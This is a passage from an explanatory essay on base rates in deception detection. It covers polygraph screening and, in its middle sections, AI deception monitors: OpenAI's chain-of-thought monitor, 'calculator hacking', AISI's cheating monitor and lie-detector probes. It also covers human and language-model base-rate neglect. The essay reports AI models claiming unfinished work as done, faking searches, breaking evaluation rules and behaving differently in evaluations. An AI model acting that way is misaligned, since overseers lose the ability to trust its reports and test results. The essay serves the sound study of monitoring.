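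The United States had already spent far more on a related programme, which cost 900 million dollars between 2007 and 2013. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* describes how the Transportation Security Administration trained airport staff to look for potential terrorists using 94 criteria, including micro-expressions. Critics objected that the agency had deployed the programme without scientific validation, and according to The Skeptic it led to racial profiling. Terrorists are so rare among air passengers that nearly everyone the staff picked out would have been innocent, even if the criteria had worked fairly well.

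The Pentagon later became interested in similar techniques for assessing credibility, including software that analyses language, according to DefenseScoop. After national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised its plans for AI tools, Sternstein asked for a response. At the end of September 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency replied that its polygraph modernisation would not include large language models, other generative AI, voice analysis or the reading of faces, including micro-expressions. It said the Defense Department would keep monitoring new techniques in case they became useful. The exclusions do not cover eye tracking. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that the same agency has funded research on a system that would turn tiny eye responses into a credibility score.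 The project appeared in its budget documents under "Insider Threat".

Converus, which sells the eye-tracking test EyeDetect, argues that laboratory results carry over to real life. It told The Intercept (2023) that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the two settings. It also says that replacing the examiner with an algorithm reduces bias. Leonard Saxe, a Brandeis University psychologist and longtime critic of polygraphs, considers the examiner irrelevant. Even if both of Converus's claims are true, similar eye responses would suggest only that the test's error rates carry over, not that the share of correct flags does.

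### Screening as a deterrent

Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic and still want the tests. A spy who expects a polygraph may not apply for the job, and an employee who believes the machine works may confess before the test gives a result. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind and might also increase public confidence in security agencies. An agency that wants only these benefits can choose a lenient threshold, so that few loyal employees fail but people still worry about the test.

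A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended in 2002 that the bureau use polygraphs more widely. It took no position on whether polygraphs detect lies, and advised against punishing anyone based on the result alone. Thomas Mauriello, a polygraph examiner and former federal agent, told Michigan Public (2025) that "the polygraph does not detect lies".

It is reasonable to argue that polygraph tests deter people, but there is little evidence for it. The council was sympathetic to the argument but said it was struck by how little scientific work there was on what makes the tests a deterrent. The harms are better documented. The Webster commission found that the CIA had once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and devastated morale.

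In Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025), a 27-year CIA veteran who had taken about a dozen polygraphs objected to a new wave of tests meant to find who had leaked to the press. He argued that the tests could discourage staff from speaking candidly inside the government and take investigators away from better work, without stopping the leaks.

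The test deters potential spies more if they think it is highly accurate, but managers who think so may relax other precautions and trust everyone who passes. To keep the deterrent without this risk, an agency would need its employees to overrate the test without its managers doing the same.

The council concluded that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to a decision about someone's job. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and the council found no such test for identifying spies.

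## What do detectors of deception by AI models report?

Unlike polygraph examiners, companies that build AI models can look for deception in a complete record of what a model wrote and did, and often in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. There are far too many records for people to read, so developers have a second model read them and label some as deceptive. The rate they publish is the share of responses that the second model labeled deceptive, so the true rate of deception could be higher or lower.

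### The monitor for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, gives results from a monitor that checked models' chains of thought for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. OpenAI defined deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it did, for example by claiming to have finished a task that it hadn't. The monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1 percent of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

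OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated that it had a precision of 81 percent and a hit rate of 84 percent.

Suppose both figures also hold in real use. Of 100,000 gpt-5-thinking responses, the monitor flags 2,100, and 1,701 of those flags are right. These are 84 percent of all the deceptive responses, so there must be 2,025 in total:

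share deceptive = flag rate × precision / hit rate = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

The result is close to the flag rate because the 399 false alarms and the 324 missed deceptions nearly cancel out. On these assumptions, 2.1 percent is close to the true rate of deception.

### Why the 81 percent may not hold

Precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI did not say what share of its test dataset was deceptive. A developer needs many deceptive examples to measure a hit rate, so the share was probably higher than in real use.

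The two flag rates give another reason to doubt that 81 percent of flags are right for both models. For that to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag about 0.4 percent of gpt-5-thinking's honest responses but nearly 1 percent of o3's. This is possible, since o3's honest responses may look more suspicious. But if the monitor has the same hit rate and false alarm rate for both models, a smaller share of its flags must be right for gpt-5-thinking, because gpt-5-thinking deceives less often.

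OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate, but we can assume one and calculate the share of responses that were deceptive, using the same formula that recovered the office's base rate from its flags. If the false alarm rate was 1 percent, the share for gpt-5-thinking is (2.1 − 1) / (84 − 1), or about 1.3 percent. The table uses a hit rate of 84 percent throughout.

| Assumed false alarm rate | gpt-5-thinking: responses deceptive | gpt-5-thinking: precision | o3: responses deceptive | o3: precision |
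|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% | 5.3% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 53% | 4.6% | 80% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 3.4% | 60% |

If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses, only about half of its flags on gpt-5-thinking are right. At 2 percent, nearly all of its flags are false alarms. Nobody outside the company knows the actual false-positive rate, and an increase of 1.6 points in it lowers the estimated rate of deception from 2.0 percent to 0.1 percent.

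The comparison between the models is more reliable, because gpt-5-thinking deceives less than o3 in every row. The flag rates may even understate the improvement. They fell by 56 percent from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but if the false alarm rate was 1 percent for both models, deception fell by 71 percent.

The flag rate also limits what share of the test conversations could have been deceptive. Suppose half were, as in most research on human lying. Out of 1,000 conversations, the monitor would have caught 420 of the 500 deceptive ones. Since those made up 81 percent of its flags, it would also have flagged about 99 of the 500 honest ones, a false alarm rate of nearly 20 percent. If honest responses in real use were similar, the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of them, but it flagged only 2.1 percent of all responses.

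So either at most about 10 percent of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. The second explanation is plausible, because a demanding test would include honest conversations that look suspicious. In that case, the monitor's precision in real use could be above or below 81 percent. OpenAI could measure this precision by having people read a random sample of the responses the monitor flagged in real use.

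### Built tests and real use

OpenAI also measured deception in situations that it had set up to provoke it, and the rates there were much higher.

| Situation | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing task with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Flags in conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

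The first three rows show what a model does when something has gone wrong, but most users never ask a question with its image removed. A monitor's precision would therefore be much higher in these tests than in ordinary conversations, particularly with o3.

Even tests meant to resemble real use can give different rates from real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes changed them in opposite directions. A base rate taken from such evaluations would probably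 be too high for these models in real use.

Test transcripts also look different from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell them apart. The model recognised between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. That false alarm rate is close to the example detector's, so if 1 transcript in 100 were a test, only about 16 percent of GPT-5.2's "test" verdicts would be right.

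OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. These methods produce different kinds of rates. Fixed evaluations measure behaviour in situations that developers chose, while monitoring counts flags in situations that arose during training or deployment. Auditors try to make the model fail, so their success rate does not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

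### Rates per 100,000

Some kinds of deception are so rare that developers count them per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict such rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

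The researchers' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the graders later found 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between their simulation and the real product.

Williams and colleagues describe all these rates as the output of graders that may be imperfect. Accurate predictions don't show how often the graders are wrong, because the same graders produced both the predicted and observed rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 20 of every 100,000 honest responses would do so before and after release, so the two rates could match despite the errors.

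Twenty false alarms per 100,000 is a rate of 0.02 percent, 250 times lower than the example detector's. False alarms at that rate would still account for more than half of the 35.2 flags for calculator hacking. Detecting such a low rate would require checking the grader on thousands of honest responses, since 5,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

The rates also change over time. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Precision measured in one month may therefore no longer hold a few months later.

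### Labels for cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, a behaviour related to deception. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to use hacking techniques, within set rules, to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. A model cheats if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution. The monitor, a language model, reads the whole record of a run and labels both the run and its individual actions. It found attempts to cheat by every model in the analysis.

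People revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and compared its labels with known cases of cheating to estimate how much it missed. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results about a model's abilities, to make sure cheating has not inflated the results.

AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. This holds only if missed cases outnumber false alarms, and AISI reports no false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating flags 100 of 1,000 runs. If its false alarm rate is 0.5 percent, about 119 runs involved cheating, so 100 is a lower bound. If the rate is 5 percent, only about 67 did, so 100 is too high. Testing the monitor on known cheating examples can't measure its false alarm rate, because none of those runs are honest.

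### False alarms at a fixed hit rate

A developer can instead fix the hit rate and report how many honest responses the detector flags. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues did this for probes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). In their dataset, DolusChat, an AI assistant holds sensitive information and each question has a truthful and a deceptive answer. The last column of the table shows the results of applying their rates to a setting where 1 response in 100 is deceptive.

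| What the probe learned from | Hit rate | Honest responses flagged | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset (models above 1 billion parameters) | 90% | Under 3% | Over 23% |
| A different dataset (Qwen models) | 90% | Over 30% | Under 3% |
| Other models' answers, then used on the model's own (Llama 8B) | High | Over 50% | Under 2% |

The probes in the first row had a nearly perfect AUROC, above 0.98, but as many as three quarters of their flags could be false where deception is this rare. The other two rows show that the choice of training examples matters more than adjusting the threshold. A developer who adjusted the threshold to keep catching 90 percent of deceptive responses would get many more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a probe's training data must cover the kind of text it will be used on.

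Other common measures leave out the false alarm rate. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor's labels agreed with those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines precision and hit rate. If both were 91.6 percent, the false alarm rate would be 8.4 percent in a test set that was half deceptive, but 0.9 percent in one that was a tenth deceptive.

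When the researchers asked three models for correct answers to 100 ethical dilemmas, the monitor flagged at most 1 percent of each model's responses, so its false alarm rate on those questions can't have been much higher than 1 percent. On another benchmark, which pressured the models without telling them to lie, it flagged between 11 and 57 percent of responses. Those responses were more ambiguous, so the false alarm rate from the easier questions may not apply to them.

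Asad and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, which prompts a model for the probability that its own answer is correct and treats a low figure as a sign of deception. The AUROC reached 0.99 when the models were instructed to give false answers and 0.89 when they weren't. A stated probability of 85 percent gives a detector score of 15 percent, which is the model's stated probability that the answer is wrong for any reason, including an honest mistake.

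### What counts as deception

These rates all depend on what someone counts as deception rather than some other fault. In one DolusChat example, an AI system knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is campaigning against. She asks how preparations for her protest are going. An answer that praises the speakers and the media coverage but leaves out the leak counts as deceptive. Some people would call that a lie by omission, while others would say the assistant answered the question.

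When AISI labels an action as cheating, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. A model can also cheat without deception by breaking a rule and openly reporting it. AISI's cheating rates therefore can't serve as a base rate for deception.

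OpenAI's monitor covered several types of deception, some fairly minor and others more worrying. The rate was higher for gpt-5-thinking than for o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when instructions required them. In many of these cases, there were no relevant sources to cite. It is debatable whether such a response misrepresents anything.

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on what counts as deception. Suppose a monitor flags 210 of 10,000 responses. In 110 of them the model made a false claim about its work, in 60 it left out sources that its instructions required, and the other 40 have nothing wrong with them. If both faults count as deception, 81 percent of the flags are correct. If only false claims count, 52 percent are. If a false claim counts only when the model's reasoning shows a plan to mislead, and 20 of the 110 meet that test, about 10 percent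 are. Each narrower definition also lowers the base rate, although the model and the monitor stay the same.

Asad and colleagues defined deception fairly strictly. Their monitor had to find an attempt to mislead, and their rules excluded ordinary errors, openly harmful answers and deceptive plans that the model considered but rejected. Responses without enough evidence counted as not deceptive. This makes the labels more consistent, but some deceptive responses are labeled as honest.

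A vague definition of deception makes the labels unreliable, so even a perfect monitor can look bad. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are deceptive, and human annotators label all of those correctly but also mark 1 percent of the honest responses as deceptive, for a total of 199 deceptive labels. A monitor that flagged only the 100 deceptive responses would appear to have a hit rate of about 50 percent. If its developer then lowered the threshold to flag the other 99, the measured hit rate would rise, but all the additional flags would be false alarms.

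## How do people misread these scores?

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) studied base-rate neglect in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that a panel had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

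The two groups should have given very different answers. Before anyone reads a description, the odds that the person is an engineer are 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 30 in the second, which is 5.4 times as high. By Bayes' theorem, the second group's odds should still be 5.4 times as high after reading the same description, however informative it is. If 50 percent was the right answer for the first group, the second group should have answered about 84 percent. On average, the groups answered 50 and 55 percent.

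Participants did know how to use a base rate. When they had no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 percent. But Kahneman and Tversky also wrote an intentionally useless description: Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Both groups gave him a 50 percent chance of being an engineer, so the useless description made their answers worse than having no description. A worthless deception score could do the same to a manager who knows that 1 statement in 100 is a lie, if she forgets that figure once she has a score for a particular employee.

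Warning people that the evidence is weak may not help much. In another of the experiments, participants predicted what students were studying from brief personality sketches. Some were told that such predictions were right about 55 percent of the time, and others about 27 percent. The second group was less confident, rating its first choices 56 percent likely to be correct on average, compared with 70 percent in the first group. But its predictions were not significantly closer to the base rates.

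### The taxicab and the mammogram

The taxicab problem is closer to lie detection because it includes error rates. In a city where 85 percent of cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness says it was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. People are asked how likely it is that the cab was Green.

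For every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green. Only 12 of those 29 cabs are Green, so the answer is 41 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports that 147 people answered essentially this question in three studies. Their most common answer and their median answer were both 80 percent.

Researchers varied the order of the information, the colours and the numbers, and the typical answer still followed the witness. In one study, participants chose between written arguments about which facts mattered, and half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though another option gave the correct reasoning. In a similar experiment, the researcher left out the base rate, and participants didn't seem to notice. So if the makers of a deception score omit the base rate, they can expect few readers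 to ask for it.

Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant to the case, but use them when they seem to help cause the outcome. If so, people told that "1 statement in 100 here is a lie" may take it as a fact about other employees. They might give more weight to "Auditors check every claim, so few people risk lying", because it gives a reason why this employee would be honest. Bar-Hillel also noted that the error already affected lie detection. In 1975 the psychologist David Lykken had criticised companies for giving polygraph tests to whole workforces in which only a few people were guilty of anything.

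*Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) describes a similar mistake by doctors. Eddy asked American physicians how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he told them that the base rate of cancer was 1 percent, and that mammograms were positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. In 10,000 women, that means 80 correct positives and about 950 false ones, so the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is just under 8 percent. About 95 in 100 physicians estimated it at around 75 percent.

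The physicians' answer of 75 percent is a clue to their mistake. Someone who used both error rates but ignored the base rate would have answered 89 percent, while someone who mistook the hit rate for the precision would have answered 80 percent, which is closer to what the physicians said. The taxicab problem can't separate these mistakes, because the witness is equally accurate about both colours and either mistake gives 80 percent.

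### Do people really ignore base rates?

The experiments persuaded many researchers that people routinely ignore base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that they had been "oversold" on this conclusion. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the task. Even the experiment with engineers and lawyers gives his view slight support, since the difference between 50 and 55 percent was small but statistically significant.

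Koehler found that people give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience. An investigator who has followed up hundreds of flags and found mostly honest people might well discount the next flag without doing any arithmetic. But she can learn this only if she finds out how the cases ended, and people who work with lie detectors often don't.

He also argued that few real decisions fit the simple Bayesian model without ambiguity. The taxicab problem, for example, gives the share of the city's cabs that are Green, but the relevant base rate is the share of hit-and-run accidents that Green cabs cause. If Green drivers are so reckless that they cause half of these accidents, 80 percent is the right answer. Participants had no evidence of this, but an investigator in a real city might.

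The same ambiguity arises in the office. When the detector flags an expense claim that conflicts with a receipt, a manager might use the 10 percent base rate of deception for such claims and estimate a 64 percent probability of deception instead of 14 percent. She has not necessarily neglected the base rate, though her colleagues could reasonably dispute the one she chose.

This defence doesn't work for every answer. An answer of 75 percent after a positive mammogram would be right only if about 26 percent of the women had cancer before the test, and Eddy had told the physicians that 1 percent did. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a reply to Koehler, called his critique persuasive but suggested he may have overstated it. It defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard for judging the answers. That seems fair, because people do use base rates but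 often far too little. Anyone who makes this criticism of a real decision has to defend the base rate they think applies.

### When a machine makes the accusation

Von Schenk and colleagues tested how people respond when a computer program, rather than a witness in a puzzle, tells them a stranger is lying. They used the classifier they had trained on short texts about weekend plans, and showed each of 2,040 recruited judges one text. The judges knew that half the texts were lies and that accusing a writer could cost that writer a bonus. They earned 50 pence for a correct verdict.

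The researchers divided the judges into four equal groups. The first had no classifier, and the second always saw the classifier's verdict. The third could buy the verdict for 5 pence. The fourth received the same offer, but anyone who accepted learned that the verdict was unavailable and got the money back.

| Judges | Accused the author | After a "lie" verdict | After a "true" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
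| No classifier | 19% | | |
| Always saw the verdict | 30% | 40% | 13% |
| Asked for the verdict and got it | 58% | 85% | 6% |
| Asked for the verdict but didn't get it | 28% | | |
| Could have asked but didn't (third group) | 20% | | |

Without the classifier, judges accused only 19 percent of authors, although they knew that 50 percent of the texts were lies. The classifier made accusations more common, mainly among the third of judges who chose to consult it. Those judges don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with, because those who asked for a prediction but didn't get one accused only 28 percent of authors, not significantly more than judges who didn't ask. They differed from the other judges in their willingness to follow the classifier when it labeled a text a lie.

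In this experiment, it made sense to follow the classifier. It was right about 67 percent of the time, while judges without it were right 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. Judges who always saw its verdict were right only 56 percent of the time, because they often didn't accuse an author whose statement it had labeled a lie. They would have earned more by following every verdict.

Following the classifier as readily in the office would do great harm, because it flags 47 percent of honest texts. It would flag about 81 of the office's 100 lies and 4,659 of its 9,900 honest statements. If managers acted on 85 percent of flags, as the judges who asked for advice did, they would correctly accuse about 69 liars and wrongly accuse nearly 4,000 honest people, assuming each statement came from a different person. The judges had learned that half the texts were lies, so managers who knew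 that lying was rare might be more careful, but the taxicab experiments give little reason to rely on that.

### When people resist the accusation

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. About half the participants saw a version that was right 54 percent of the time, and the others saw one that was right 89 percent of the time. The verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider.

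When the AI's verdict was "lie", participants moved an average of 19 points towards "true". When its verdict was "true", they moved only 5 points towards "lie". They also moved further away from a "lie" verdict when the AI was more confident in it. The researchers had expected higher confidence to make the accurate version of the AI more persuasive.

Some of that increase may come from the slider itself. Suppose a participant always stops halfway between the AI's verdict and the undecided midpoint. She moves 2.5 points from a verdict of −5 but 22.5 points from a verdict of −45, even though she gives the AI the same weight both times and ends up more suspicious after the confident verdict. But the slider can't explain why people resisted verdicts of "lie" more than verdicts of "true". In a separate analysis of the size of these movements, regardless of direction, confidence made a significant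 difference only when the AI's verdict was "lie".

Participants did not improve on the AI's verdicts by departing from them. Loconte and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the final judgments separated lies from truths. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from its verdicts more.

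In an earlier experiment, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) collected 1,640 truthful and deceptive answers about people's plans, which a program classified with 69 percent accuracy. When human judges could overrule the program, accuracy fell to chance. When they could only adjust its score within a set range, they did no better than the program alone. The researchers thought that truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest, could explain the result.

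### More accusing than people, less accusing than the machine

Both results can hold at once because the studies made different comparisons. von Schenk and colleagues mainly compared people who had a detector with people who didn't, and found that the detector increased accusations. Loconte and colleagues compared people's judgments with the detector's, and found that people were less inclined to accuse. In von Schenk's experiment, people who always saw the detector's verdict accused 30 percent of authors, more than the 19 percent accused by people without it but far less than the 64 percent it classified as liars.

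Whether people asked for the advice also matters. In von Schenk's experiment, judges who paid for a verdict followed 85 percent of accusations, while those who saw one without asking followed only 40 percent. Everyone in Loconte's experiment saw the AI's verdicts without asking, and a border guard whose tablet shows a score for every traveller is in a similar position. A manager who runs a detector on one employee's statement because she finds it suspicious is more like the judges who paid. Her suspicion may also be justified, in which case the base rate of deception is higher among the statements she checks than across the office.

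A false accusation hurts the accused and can embarrass the accuser, which probably explains some of the caution. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm lets people shift the responsibility away from themselves. But their results don't point only to blame-shifting, because judges' belief that the classifier made few false accusations predicted whether they asked for its advice, while how guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation did not. Loconte and colleagues found that people still resisted when they got no bonus for accuracy and were told nothing about what would happen to a person they accused.

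Nobody has shown that professionals behave the same way. An airport guard might face more criticism for letting a smuggler through than for delaying an honest traveller, and so might be less cautious about accusing people than the online volunteers were. An employer who fears a lawsuit over an unfair dismissal might be more cautious than either.

Whether rejecting an accusation is a mistake depends on the base rate. Half the statements that Loconte and colleagues used were lies, so when the accurate AI labeled a statement a lie, it was usually right and participants who rejected the label were usually wrong. In the office, where 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, a detector with the same 89 percent accuracy on both lies and honest statements would flag 89 lies and 1,089 honest statements. Only about 8 percent of its accusations would be right, so someone who rejected them all would be right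 about 92 percent of the time.

The participants' caution would still be far too small a correction for the office. A verdict of −25 on the slider corresponds to a 75 percent chance of a lie, if the score is calibrated for an even split. Moving it by the average 19 points gives 56 percent, while correcting it for the office's base rate instead gives about 3 percent. People who trust others by default will sometimes reach the right verdict where lies are rare, but they don't instinctively adjust their trust to how rare the lies are.

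### What jurors believe about false allegations

In the laboratory, experimenters usually supply the base rate, but jurors have to estimate it themselves, and their estimates may differ widely. Helm (2023), in *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, asked 200 UK adults what percentage of rape allegations are false. The average answer was 14.5 percent and the median was 10, with some answers below 5 percent and a few above 50.

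Helm compares these answers with research that puts the rate of false allegations at about 2 to 10 percent. One large British study estimated it at around 3 percent. The true rate is hard to establish because an allegation that investigators can't prove is not necessarily false. An older review of 20 studies found estimates from 1.5 to 90 percent. Even so, the average person in Helm's survey seems to have overestimated the rate.

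Reading about a case can also change people's idea of the base rate. In a second experiment, Helm had 340 people read about a girl who accused her teacher of sexual assault, which the teacher denied. Participants who had received no statistics then estimated that 30 percent of such allegations are false. In the earlier survey, where people answered without reading about a case, the average was about 14 percent. If a juror's doubts about one witness raise her estimate of how often witnesses lie, and she then uses that estimate to judge the same witness, she counts her doubts twice. A manager could make the same mistake by taking a suspicious score as a sign that lying in the office is more common than she had thought.

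Helm gave the other participants a statistic before they read the case. Some read that about 4 to 8 percent of child sexual assault allegations are false, and others read that about 92 to 96 percent are true, which is the same base rate. Participants then rated how accurate and honest the girl and the teacher were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What participants read first | Average rating of the girl | Average rating of the teacher |
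|---|---|---|
| No statistic | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 92 to 96 percent of allegations are true | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| 4 to 8 percent of allegations are false | 5.8 | 5.9 |

People who read that most allegations are true believed the girl more, and their odds of finding the teacher guilty were more than twice those of people given no statistic. A second group, who read that a few allegations are false, believed the teacher more, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group given no statistic. The second group had understood the number, though. When Helm asked afterwards how common false allegations are, their average estimate was the lowest of the three groups, at about 8 percent.

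Helm's explanation is that people remember the exact figure but decide using its gist. "Most allegations are true" favours the accuser, while "some allegations are false" reminds people that this one might be. So the correct base rate can push people's judgment the wrong way, depending on whether they read the percentage of allegations that are true or the percentage that are false. The participants read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial, and knew their decisions wouldn't affect a real defendant, so the effect on actual juries could be smaller.

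### Do language models neglect base rates?

Language models increasingly do the reading that human judges used to do, including in OpenAI's and AISI's monitors. Early tests suggested that they neglect base rates too. *CogBias* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. But results varied with the questions and the model. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, including one on base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. GPT-4's answers were mostly rational.

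Some models have made the opposite error. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes a repeat of the engineers-and-lawyers experiment with six models. All of them gave lower probabilities when there were 30 engineers than when there were 70, as they should. But DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 2.5 Max often repeated the base rate, which is correct only if the description is worthless. A monitor that reasoned this way would give every employee in the office a 1 percent chance of lying, whatever they said.

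Newer models can do the arithmetic. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of its base-rate questions use the example detector's error rates and the office's base rate, so the right answer is 13.91 percent. Others raise the base rate to 10 or 30 percent.

The models' accuracy depended on how Jhang asked for the answer. In later tests, models that worked through the calculation in a few short steps had almost no error. Asking them to attach weights to several possible answers increased their average error by 2.75 percentage points, which is small compared with the 39 points by which the typical person misses the taxicab answer. But Jhang also found that models with near-perfect arithmetic could still be swayed by the context of a question.

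A model that passes such a test could still neglect the base rate when it reads a real transcript. The test question states how common the condition is and how often the detector errs, but a monitor often has only the transcript and an instruction to look for deception, so it lacks the numbers the formula needs. Telling the monitor that deception is rare might not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most models acting as safety judges kept the same verdict in a large majority of cases after receiving new information about the context. That information was not about base rates, but the result suggests that it can be hard to change such judges' verdicts.

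In Markowitz and Levine's test of truth-default theory, models working from the idea that most people are honest flagged few statements as lies, but they could hardly tell lies from honest statements. Knowing that lies are rare can make a judge more cautious without helping the judge identify the lies.

Models can also use a base rate correctly and then criticise someone else for using it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' theorem requires. But the models harshly judged the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned the same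 way and concluded that the man was more likely to be the doctor. People had done the same in an earlier study, though less strongly.

Someone may accept that a group has a higher base rate and still think it unfair to hold that against one of its members, so the criticism isn't simply an arithmetical mistake. The objection has some force in lie detection, for example if a border service wanted to raise the scores of all travellers from one country because more of them had lied in the past. A person who refuses to do this has made a moral choice, and an experiment that records only the final probability can't distinguish that choice from base-rate neglect. Vitali and Banaji studied judgments about gender and jobs, so it is uncertain whether a model would rate an investigator as harshly for relying on base rates of lying.

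### Two ways to misread 14 percent

Suppose the example detector flags an employee's statement, and her manager sees "deceptive" in red with "14 percent" beside it. The manager could misread the result in two different ways.

She could treat the flag as a finding of guilt, because the red label looks like a verdict and the number looks like a technical detail. If she also remembers the 80 percent hit rate, she may think the chance of a lie is 80 percent, the same mistake many people made with the taxicab witness.

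The manager could also misread a 14 percent probability as proof of innocence because it is well below half. But the flagged statement is 14 times as likely to be a lie as the average statement in the office, which has a 1 percent chance of being one. If she dismissed every flag, she would miss all 80 of the lies that the detector had caught.

Both managers forget the 1 percent base rate. One sees guilt, but lies are so rare that the employee is probably honest despite strong evidence of deception. The other sees innocence because she compares 14 percent with 50 or 100 percent, when she should compare it with 1 percent.

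There is far more evidence for the first mistake than for the second. In the taxicab and mammogram experiments, people overestimated the probability. Von Schenk's judges saw only "true" or "false", without a percentage that might have reassured them. Some of Loconte's participants did see weak accusations, but these appeared on a slider, and half the statements were lies. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a flag with a low percentage when lying is rare.

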